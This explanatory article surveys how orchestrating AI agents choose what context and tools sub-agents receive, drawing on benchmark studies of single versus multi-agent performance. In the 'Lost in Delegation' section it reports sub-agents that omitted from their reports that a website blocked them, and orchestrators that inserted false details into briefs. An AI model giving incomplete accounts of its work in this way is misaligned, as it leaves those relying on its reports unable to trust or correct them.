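# Choosing what a sub-agent sees: selected context and tools instead of the full history

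## What a sub-agent is and what it can see

A sub-agent is a running copy of an AI model that carries out one part of a larger task for another copy, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits up the task, writes an instruction for each sub-agent and uses the results. Coding assistants use sub-agents to search large bodies of code or to run tests, and research assistants use them to follow several lines of inquiry at once. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, wrote in March that the pattern was widely supported in coding agents. Each sub-agent works from a separate text, so the orchestrator has to choose what goes into that text and which tools the sub-agent may use. These choices affect the quality and cost of the work.

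### The context window

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in its context window, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. Developers measure the window in tokens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists a window of one million tokens for the 2026 model of that name, or about 2,500 pages by the same measure.

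The model keeps no memory between outputs. A chat assistant can refer to something a user wrote ten minutes ago because the program around the model sends the earlier conversation with each new message. Even with a window of 2,500 pages, it helps to select what the model sees, because accuracy tends to fall as the text in the window grows longer (context degradation).

### An agent is a model in a loop

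Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. A tool is a function that a program makes available to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the history, the full record of messages, tool calls and results so far. The model then reads the longer history and writes its next output. The loop ends when that output contains no tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026), which describes the pair's software for building agents, reduces an agent to three components: a model, a set of tools and a context.

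Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. Anthropic's developer documentation describes nearly the same job. In the first turn, the model calls a tool that runs the tests, and the output, which shows three failures, enters the history. In the second, it reads the login code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it tells the user about the fix in plain text, and the loop stops.

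Nothing leaves the history along the way. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a slightly longer session of this kind, in which the agent repairs a bug that locks users out when their login renews itself. Adding up the simulated token counts gives the following:

| What enters the history | Tokens added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Standing setup: system prompt, notes from earlier sessions, project instructions, names of tools and skills | 7,850 | 7,850 |
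| The user's request | 45 | 7,895 |
| Contents of four files | 6,900 | 14,795 |
| Project rules that load along with those files | 670 | 15,465 |
| Results of a text search | 600 | 16,065 |
| The model's written analysis | 800 | 16,865 |
| Two edits, with messages from an automatic formatter | 1,220 | 18,085 |
| Output of the test run | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| Closing summary for the user | 400 | 19,685 |

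The request makes up 45 of almost 20,000 tokens. Most of what the session adds after that is file contents, which the user never sees on screen. This bug is small. According to Anthropic, a request to rework the whole login module and update its tests can take dozens of tool calls. At the sizes in the table, those calls would add tens of thousands more tokens. The model has to work from this whole record at every turn, although a prompt cache (stored computation for text it has already read) reduces the processing needed to reread it.

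### Delegation as a tool call

An orchestrator hands work to a sub-agent by writing a tool call with arguments, as it would for a file search. The program then starts a new model instance with its own context window and puts the orchestrator's brief into it. The new instance runs its own loop, with its own tool calls and its own growing history. When it stops, only its final message, the report, goes into the orchestrator's history, as the result of the call. Roman and Roman build sub-agents this way, as a tool that contains an agent.

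Later in the simulated session, after the login bug is fixed, the user asks for a sub-agent to research how the code handles session timeouts. The orchestrator writes a 120-token task prompt. The sub-agent starts with about 3,700 tokens of standing setup, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report. Including the 80 tokens that Anthropic counts for launching the sub-agent, the orchestrator's history grows by 500 tokens, whereas reading the files directly would have added 6,100. The gap is wider on larger jobs. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the same arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent, where test logs and exploration notes stay out of the main conversation and only summaries come back.

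The separation works in both directions, so the sub-agent knows nothing about the task except what it receives or can look up. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator passes the sub-agent a single string of text. The orchestrator's conversation, tool results and system prompt do not carry over, so Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* advises developers to put any file paths, error messages or decisions the sub-agent needs into that string.

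A Claude Code sub-agent normally starts with its own system prompt, its tool definitions and the project's standing instructions in its context window. It also gets a snapshot of the code repository's state, as Anthropic explains in its guide to sub-agents. Two built-in types, for searching and planning, skip the snapshot and the project instructions to save time and money. Claude Code also offers the fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's full history instead of a fresh context.

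In the login example, a sub-agent with a file-reading tool can open the same code files the orchestrator opened, though it has to read them again. But it cannot look up what exists only in the orchestrator's history. For example, the user may have said at the start that the old login page has to keep working, or the orchestrator may have tried a repair and dropped it because it broke something else. If the brief leaves out such details, the sub-agent may see no sign that anything is missing.

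A sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own. It then acts as their orchestrator and has to choose what context and tools they get. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation.

### Four things to set: (I, C, T, M)

Earlier systems with several agents mostly fixed the roles and the order of work in advance. One of them, MetaGPT, copied a software company, with a product manager and an architect who passed work along set channels. Newer systems call sub-agents as tools, but Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, argue that they tend to do so in one of two limited ways. Some treat a sub-agent as little more than a clean context window, with no special equipment for the job. Others rely on a fixed set of specialists that people designed beforehand, which will not cover every subtask that comes up. Their own system, AOrchestra, puts together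 a new sub-agent for each subtask, and they describe any agent by four settings:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

- **I, the instruction**, states the current objective and what counts as success. For the login test: find out why it fails and name the line at fault.
- **C, the context**, is the material the orchestrator selects for the sub-agent to work from. Here that could be the error message, the paths of the two relevant files and a note on the repair that did not work.
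- **T, the tools**, is the set of tools the sub-agent may call, and so the set of actions open to it. A sub-agent that only has to find the fault might get file reading and search, without editing.
- **M, the model**, is the language model that runs the sub-agent. A cheaper one may be enough for a search.

Ruan and colleagues group the first two as working memory (what the agent must achieve and what evidence it has) and the last two as capabilities (what it can do). The grouping is useful because either half can fail alone. For example, a sub-agent sent to fix a failing test will make no progress if it has no tool for opening files, or if its brief omits the test's name.

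In these terms, the brief is the instruction (I) and the context (C) together. Claude Code sends both in a single string and treats tools and model as separate settings, while AOrchestra has separate fields for the instruction and the context. The conference version of *AOrchestra*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, lists the same four parts in a different order and calls the instruction the "task".

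In many systems the orchestrator can also do some of the work itself, by editing a file or running a command. AOrchestra's orchestrator cannot. It has two actions:

A = {Delegate(Φ), Finish(y)}

Delegate(Φ) starts a sub-agent with the four settings in Φ and returns its report, which typically contains a short summary of the result, any files or references the sub-agent produced, and error messages if it failed. Finish(y) ends the task with the answer y. After each report, the orchestrator's state updates as sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), where sₜ is the state before the step, aₜ is the action and oₜ is the report. The orchestrator never opens files or web pages itself, so it learns about them only through these reports. The stated aim is to maximise the expected value of success minus λ times cost, where success is 1 or 0 and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for lower cost.

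Ruan and colleagues describe one run in detail. The question was how many figures in a set of the twelve Chinese zodiac animals, shown at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015, have a visible hand. In its first brief, the orchestrator suggested museum catalogue numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated drawings. In the second, it warned the next sub-agent not to use them. A later sub-agent found that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the orchestrator copied this finding into the context of the following brief. On the tenth attempt, the orchestrator called Finish with the correct answer, 11. Each sub-agent started without the history of earlier attempts, so one sub-agent's finding could help the next only if the orchestrator included it in the brief.

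In the formal description, an AOrchestra sub-agent works from I and C alone, but in the prompts for two of the three test sets, the developers also include the user's original question for reference, so the sub-agent can see the overall goal even if the orchestrator's instruction is narrow. On Terminal-Bench, one of those two sets, the sub-agent can look up less than usual because it starts in a fresh container, a sealed-off copy of the machine, without the software that earlier sub-agents installed. The orchestrator is instructed in its prompt to list the steps that worked so that the next sub-agent can repeat them.

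### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from three public sets of tasks. GAIA has questions that someone might ask a general assistant, like the one about the zodiac figures. Answering them takes web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, screened by people to remove faulty cases. The agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks on a Linux command line, such as installing and configuring software, which are graded by automatic tests.

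Scores are usually reported as pass@1, the percentage of tasks a system solves in a single try. Pass@3 is the percentage it solves at least once in three tries, so it is normally higher. A try is one full run of the system, including all its sub-agents. In AOrchestra, the orchestrator had up to ten attempts per run, and each sub-agent had up to 50 steps. To save money, Ruan and colleagues ran only 100 SWE-bench tasks and 70 Terminal-Bench tasks, but they ran all 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set. With 70 tasks, each one counts for 1.4 points of the Terminal-Bench score.

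## Why a shorter context can produce better work

The case for giving a sub-agent a shorter context depends on how badly real models read long ones. A perfect reader would never do better with a selection than with the full history, according to a theorem from information theory. Passing on the full history, as a fork does, also avoids the risk of an incomplete brief, and the login session would fill only 2% of a window of one million tokens.

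### The argument for passing everything

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of eight files, and a test log in the history narrows it down to two. Finding the right file takes three yes-or-no questions without the log and one with it, so the log saves two questions, which is two bits of information. Mutual information, written I(Y;C), is the reduction in uncertainty about the correct answer Y from reading the context C, averaged over the cases that could occur. It is zero when C has no bearing on Y.

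Now let M be a message that an agent writes using only C, such as a brief. The data processing inequality states:

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C)

A brief that narrows the bug to four files has lost one of the log's two bits of information about where the bug is, and no rewording of the log can provide more than two. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this limit to systems whose agents pass each other messages. They show that the lowest error rate achievable from the full context C is no higher than the lowest achievable from a message M based on it, because a reader who has C can write M first and then use the best method of answering from M.

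The inequality applies only to information the message takes from C. A sub-agent that opens a new file or searches the web adds information, and the inequality does not rule out a gain from that.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. The sequential design is the closest to a single agent. A planner divides the question into steps, a series of agents works through them on equal shares of the budget, and a final agent assembles the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two question sets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

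| Thinking budget in tokens | One agent | Sequential design | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent led the sequential design by three to four points, but its lead over the best multi-agent design shrank to 0.3 points at the largest budget. Multi-agent designs scored higher in some individual comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,000 tokens, a debate between two agents scored 44.4% on the harder question set, against 41.3% for one agent. But Gemini treats the budget only as a guide, and the debating agents produced about twice as much visible reasoning, so this comparison was not really equal.

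The published prompts contain a short question and no documents, and every agent in the sequential design saw that question in full. The experiments therefore show that splitting up reasoning can worsen results when the context is short. They don't test what happens when an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens of context and passes 1,000 to a sub-agent.

### When the reader misses things

A model can fail to use facts that are in its context. Tran and Kiela call the part of C that the model effectively uses the degraded context, C̃. M still cannot contain more about Y than C does, but it can contain more than C̃ does.

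To find when a sequential design outperforms a single agent, the researchers damaged the context of Qwen3-30B by increasing amounts. The model wrote its reasoning, a program replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, and the model then answered from the damaged text. With 30% of the tokens replaced, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential design 21.7%. At 50%, the scores were 23.1% and 22.3%. At 70%, the sequential design led 22.5% to 20.0%. Blanking out 70% of the text also put the sequential design ahead, by about one point. Deleting 70% of the text or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

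The damage is a crude imitation of a long history, because a long history still contains its facts even if the model overlooks them. The experiment also left intact the short outputs that the sequential agents passed to one another. So the ranking can reverse, but the experiment doesn't show how long a history must be before it does.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to calculate that point. In their model, a task has L steps and succeeds only if every step does. Steps fail independently, each with probability ε(c), which never falls as the number of tokens in the context, c, grows. Anchan and Sen convert this probability to a loss, g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)), because the losses of successive steps add up.

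A single agent starts with c₀ tokens and adds k tokens per step, so it carries out step t with c₀ + kt tokens in view. The alternative is a relay of fresh agents, one per step, each starting from a note of s tokens by its predecessor. A fresh agent always works at c₀ + s + k. The difference between the two is the attention tax:

aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Each handoff also has a price h, the handoff tax, for what the note fails to convey. The relay wins when the attention taxes from step 2 to step L add up to more than (L − 1)h. If g rises in a straight line with slope λ, the condition becomes:

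L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen give an example with assumed values: 400 tokens per step, notes of 300 tokens, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so the relay does better on tasks of 22 steps or more. Handing off after every step is wasteful, and the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)), or four to five in this example. If accuracy does not depend on context length, the attention tax is zero and a single agent always does at least as well as a relay, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

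Anchan and Sen tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions cancel or release an earlier one and identify it only by number, so the agent has to find the amount in its history or in a note. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. From these rates and a separate measurement of the handoff tax, they predicted that fresh agents with five transactions each would start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions. The table gives the percentage of ledgers without errors, excluding errors in percentage fees because a wrong balance automatically makes those wrong too.

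| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The predictions for the fresh agents were off by at most nine points. But all three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the test could not show one agent outperforming fresh agents on short ledgers. The estimate of the handoff tax was also imprecise (0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18). The notes were easy to write because references reached back at most 12 transactions and the instructions told each agent to list the last 12, whereas an orchestrator usually has to work out which facts will matter.

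### Length, distracting text and position

The ledger curve comes from one small model, and its context filled with similar-looking transactions as it grew longer. Whether an orchestrator should filter, and what it should remove, depends on whether the results worsened because of the model's size, the context's length, or the similarity of the transactions.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the problem widely known. The company, which works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. It kept the question and the sentence with the answer fixed while adding unrelated text, and accuracy fell as the input grew.

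Later models handle long inputs better but still lose accuracy on them. In the MRCR v2 test, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In OpenAI's results with eight such requests, reproduced by the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.5's score fell from 98.1% to 74.0% over the same ranges. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives a score of 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at one million tokens. A longer conversation in this test can also contain more material that resembles the target, so the scores do not isolate the effect of length.

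In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) varied only the text around the evidence, keeping the context length and the evidence's position constant. The model had to recall a four-digit code from a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." When the filler was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's recall accuracy stayed at 96% or above up to 32,000 tokens.

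Du and colleagues had earlier argued that length alone harms performance. They hid the added text from the model but kept the gap it left in the position numbering, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated this in the code task at 32,000 tokens. Hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower it, so the unnatural gap is a likelier cause there than length. Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters, but Tran and Saparov (2026) reported compatible results for much larger models in *GraphNIAH*. They asked models whether a chain of citations in the text connected two scientific papers. As the text grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but this drop was not statistically significant with at most 100 questions per setting. The chain's length had a clearer effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash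 scored 83% to 87% with up to 16 papers in the chain and 59% with 32.

Unrelated text can make a model's work worse. In a multiple-choice test, Liu found that about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut a small model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose in front of arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers hardly changed (5.5% without the prose, 6% with all of it), but the share of replies without the requested answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. The instruction to write that line came before the prose, and they suggest that repeating it next to the problem might be enough to fix this, without any filtering.

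**Distracting text.** When Liu replaced the neutral filler with sentences in the same format as the evidence, accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu attributes this to attention, the weights a model assigns to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Thousands of unrelated tokens receive little weight, but because the weights add up to one, a few that resemble the evidence can draw most of the weight it would have received. In shorter contexts, the attention on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, and length for at most 8%.

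Nearly all of this drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so part of the drop occurred because the question had no clear answer. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above in contexts without a contradiction, though this could be checked only for inputs of about 2,000 tokens or less. An agent's history also contains contradictions, such as a setting's values before and after an edit, but the order of events usually shows which value is current.

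Distractors that leave the answer clear have smaller and less consistent effects. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that a Claude model lost 11 points when distractors in the format of the evidence replaced unrelated filler at roughly equal length. GPT-4.1 lost 3 points, which could be chance. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others to find a run of words in alphabetical order within about 128,000 tokens. Near misses, which were runs with two words swapped, made this harder at the same length. In GraphNIAH, however, the type of filler made no clear difference, whether it was computer code, essays or more citation networks like the one in the question.

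Evidence from working agents fits both explanations. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that search for answers over many steps. The agents often gave up, or offered an answer they doubted, long before their context windows were full. This was generally more common when a larger share of the steps had failed, even in histories of similar length, and more common in longer histories, even with a similar share of failed steps. Telling the agents to keep searching had almost no effect. Removing old tool results once the history passed 32,000 tokens raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 35.0% to 44.6% on one set of hard web searches. The agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain comes from extra work that the shorter context made possible.

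Chroma found no notable difference between 11 positions of the answer sentence, but other tests do find one. In *General Decision Models* (2026), all three models were least accurate when the key sentence was near the middle of texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that moving a problem from the end to the middle lowered five models' scores by 22 to 94 points at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, when the surrounding text consisted of other problems without solutions. Four newer models still had this weakness, but most of them lost little when the surrounding problems came with solutions. Deleting the middle for this reason would be a mistake because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, text that a model finds hard to use may still hold the answer.

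A brief can leave out failed attempts and material that only looks relevant, and it can put a buried fact in a prominent place. These are better reasons to filter the context than the token count alone.

### The orchestrator reads the same history

The orchestrator is also a model with a long context, so it may overlook the same facts when writing the brief as it would when solving the task. It writes the brief M from its own degraded context C̃, so the data processing inequality applies again, giving I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C̃), and filtering seems to gain nothing.

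C̃ depends on what the model is trying to do, so filtering can help where picking out the relevant facts is easier than solving the task with everything in view. Copying an error message and two file paths out of a long session is a simple lookup, while repairing the fault may take many steps of reasoning, and old logs and abandoned ideas can mislead the model at any of them. Writing notes before the history grows long can also help. In the ledger experiment, each agent wrote its note with about 2,400 tokens in view, so none had to summarise a long history. An orchestrator can do something similar by recording decisions as they are made.

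In other tasks, selecting the context is as hard as solving the task. To pick the citations that connect two papers, the orchestrator would have to find the connection, which is already the answer. GraphNIAH also includes a counting task (how many papers can be reached from a given one) in which every link in the network matters, so a brief could drop the unrelated filler but nothing from the network. GPT-5.6 Luna got none of the counting questions right.

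Models may also stop searching too soon. Luna scored 68% on multiple-choice questions. When Tran and Saparov added the option that none of the papers was reachable, which was never correct, Luna's score fell to 14% and it wrote only about half as much. An orchestrator that stopped searching its history this early would leave gaps in the brief. If the history contains contradictions, the orchestrator may also copy an outdated value and drop the current one. Nothing in the brief would then show the sub-agent that the value is outdated.

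### A break-even calculation

How complete does a brief have to be? The following numbers are invented for illustration. A sub-agent solves a task with probability 0.80 when it gets the full history, 0.95 when it gets a complete brief and 0.40 when the brief lacks something it needs. If p is the chance that the brief is complete, filtering pays when:

0.95p + 0.40(1 − p) > 0.80

This gives p > 0.40/0.55, so the orchestrator has to write a complete brief about 73% of the time to break even. The threshold is this high because an incomplete brief loses 40 points, while a complete one gains only 15.

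The requirement for each fact is stricter. If the task needs three facts and the orchestrator keeps each with probability r, independently of the others, the brief is complete with probability r³. Filtering then helps only if r is above roughly 0.90. With ten facts, r has to be above about 0.97. If omissions tend to occur together, r can be somewhat lower, because more briefs are then complete.

A brief gives higher average accuracy than the full history when p, the probability that the brief is complete, exceeds (F − I)/(B − I), where F is the accuracy with the full history, B with a complete brief and I with an incomplete one. If the sub-agent reads long histories well and F is 0.90, the threshold rises to 91%. If the history is so long or confusing that F drops to 0.60, the threshold falls to 36%. Real values have to come from experiments such as Ruan and colleagues' comparison of sub-agents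 that received no context, all of it or a selection.

Tools that let the sub-agent look up most of what the brief omits might raise I from 0.40 to 0.70. With F back at 0.80, the brief would then need to be complete only 40% of the time.

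## Deciding whether to delegate the task

In the break-even calculation, a sub-agent does the work, but the orchestrator can also do it itself. It then avoids writing a brief and reading a report, but every file and search result it reads stays in its history. When researchers compare the two options, delegation sometimes almost doubles a single agent's score and sometimes cuts it by more than half. The outcome depends on the task, the model and how much computation each option is allowed.

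### Gains on research tasks

The best-known result in favour of delegation comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents searching in parallel, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This appears to be a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 20% to 38%, for example, or from 45% to 86%.

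One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided the work among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This task suits delegation unusually well because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing any other's, and once it has the names, it no longer needs the web pages.

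By February 2026, a single agent could do much of this kind of work. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that one agent scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and a multi-agent system scored 86.6%. BrowseComp differs from the internal test, so the two gains don't show a trend, but when one agent already scores 84%, a multi-agent system has little room to improve on it.

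Larger gains still occur with other models. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a team with sub-agents scored 87.3 on a web research benchmark, compared with 73.9 for a plain single agent. But on PRL-Bench, where sustained reasoning raises scores, a different single-agent program outscored the team.

### How much of the gain is extra tokens

In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Delegation therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the 90.2% gain was not measured at equal token use. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp results, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The company concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on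 the problem.

The 80% figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a single agent would do as well with four times the tokens. In 2025, that many tokens often wouldn't fit in a single agent's context window. The research system's orchestrator had to save its plan outside the window because the program cut the context off at 200,000 tokens. Using separate windows got around that limit, which matters less for a model with a window of one million tokens.

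*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a direct test with GPT-5.5 on questions about data sets. The researchers gave a single agent as many model calls as the orchestrated system had used on the same question, and rejected any final answer until it had used them all. This closed only a small part of the accuracy gap between the two. The single agent looked at the data about once per run, then repeated an answer until it ran out of calls. In 50% to 86% of runs, it had already given that answer before looking. The orchestrated system did better because the orchestrator asked for specific evidence and specialists had to return it. But a single agent that answers before looking at the data is a weak baseline, and other models may make better use of extra calls.

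### Results at equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total number of rounds, so each agent in a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The table shows their results for the design with an orchestrator, averaged over nine models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

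| Benchmark | One agent, % | Orchestrator with sub-agents, % | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | −50.3% |

This design lowered the score by 19% on Terminal-Bench, and all four designs lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified, by 2% to 15%. These two results are based on only 20 tasks each.

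Records of individual runs explain the two extremes. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator split this task among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and the third did the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three. A financial analysis, by contrast, has parts that agents can research in parallel, such as news and company filings, and the single agent did not research each part deeply enough.

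Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, they report that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of extra agents in 94% of the configurations they tested it on. They call it a practical selection rule and do not claim it holds universally.

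The rule is more reliable for deciding against delegation than for deciding in favor of it. On BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent scored well below 45%, but the orchestrator did no better. There are also exceptions in the other direction. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the single agent scored 73.9, and the team still scored 13 points higher.

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a similar division between kinds of task. Generic multi-agent methods consistently scored below a single agent on command-line tasks and on building code libraries, but splitting the work appeared to help on research reports and everyday tasks, whose parts are easier to separate.

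### Independent questions can still go wrong

If separable parts were all that delegation needed, a list of unrelated factual questions would be an ideal case. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested exactly this. They wrote prompts that each ask for several facts, using four datasets:

- the publication years of five books
- the ages at which the winners of a particular Nobel Prize received it
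- the economic growth rates (GDP) of four countries in a given year
- the launch years of four products that won a design award

Each dataset has one part with facts from before the models' training data ends and one part with facts from 2025 or 2026. A model may have learned the older facts in training but has to look up the newer ones.

The researchers ran every prompt in four set-ups. In the first, a model answered without tools. In the second, a single agent could search the web and open pages. In the third, forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to give each item to a fresh sub-agent that could search. In the fourth, optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer an item itself if it knew the answer. The orchestrator and its sub-agents always ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-30B. For five books, the single agent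 could make 10 searches and open 15 pages. The orchestrator could make 10 calls to sub-agents, each with two searches and three pages, so delegation allowed twice as many searches and page views in total.

| Set-up | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

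Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 and better in 7.

The averages hide large differences between models. On GDP figures for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. On new books, forced delegation lowered its score from 0.91 to 0.60. GPT-5's two drops under forced delegation account for about five of the nine points lost on average after the cutoff. Qwen, the weakest model when working alone, gained from forced delegation in six of eight cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained slightly on GDP and lost nine points on new books.

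**An agent can add false details when it delegates.** When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The sub-agent returned the correct year for the song, 2015, which was wrong for the book. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title was. These details were right 93% of the time for older books but 6% of the time for new ones. When GPT-5 worked alone, the details it added to its searches for new books were right 63% of the time. A single agent can also recover more easily, because it sees both its own assumption and the search results that contradict it.

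The prompts may have encouraged this error. Stojanovska and colleagues give an example that asks for the release year of "each of the following" and lists titles without saying that they are books. A single agent that learns that one title is a novel can guess that the others are too, but separate sub-agents cannot learn this from each other.

A sub-agent's report can leave out failures that the orchestrator needs to know about. On items where websites blocked the agents, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was forced and 52% when it was optional. A single agent sees which site failed and can try another. In one GDP run, an orchestrator told its sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The sub-agent didn't mention the block in its report, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same problem.

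**Distrust of correct reports.** One orchestrator received the correct year for a 2016 novel but overruled it on the mistaken premise that the book had come out in 2022. Orchestrators challenged at most 0.3% of correct answers. More often, they gave the same item to a sub-agent again, which mainly wastes money. They did this after 6.4% of correct answers before the cutoff and 8.8% after it.

The researchers tried two extra instructions as fixes. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches had almost no effect. Telling sub-agents to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on the new GDP figures from 0.35 to 0.44 when delegation was forced and from 0.43 to 0.51 when it was optional. Both results were still far below the 0.89 it achieved alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by eight to nine percentage points.

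All four models are more than a year old, and the size of GPT-5's collapse may not predict how its successors perform. Delegation also had little chance to help with these tasks, because a search for four or five facts seldom fills a context window. But the causes of such failures arise wherever one agent rewrites a request for another and sees only its final answer, so delegating independent subtasks is safe only if the brief is also accurate.

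### Building whole programs

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on much longer programming tasks. The coding agent Codex built complete programs or libraries, either alone or with permission to start sub-agents. The tasks came from NL2Repo and ProgramBench. Both supply a written specification for each task. ProgramBench also supplies a working copy of the program, without its source code, so the agent can compare its version with the original. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the finished code passes, and each row below covers 30 randomly drawn tasks.

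| Model and benchmark | Score alone | Score with sub-agents | Cost alone | Cost with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
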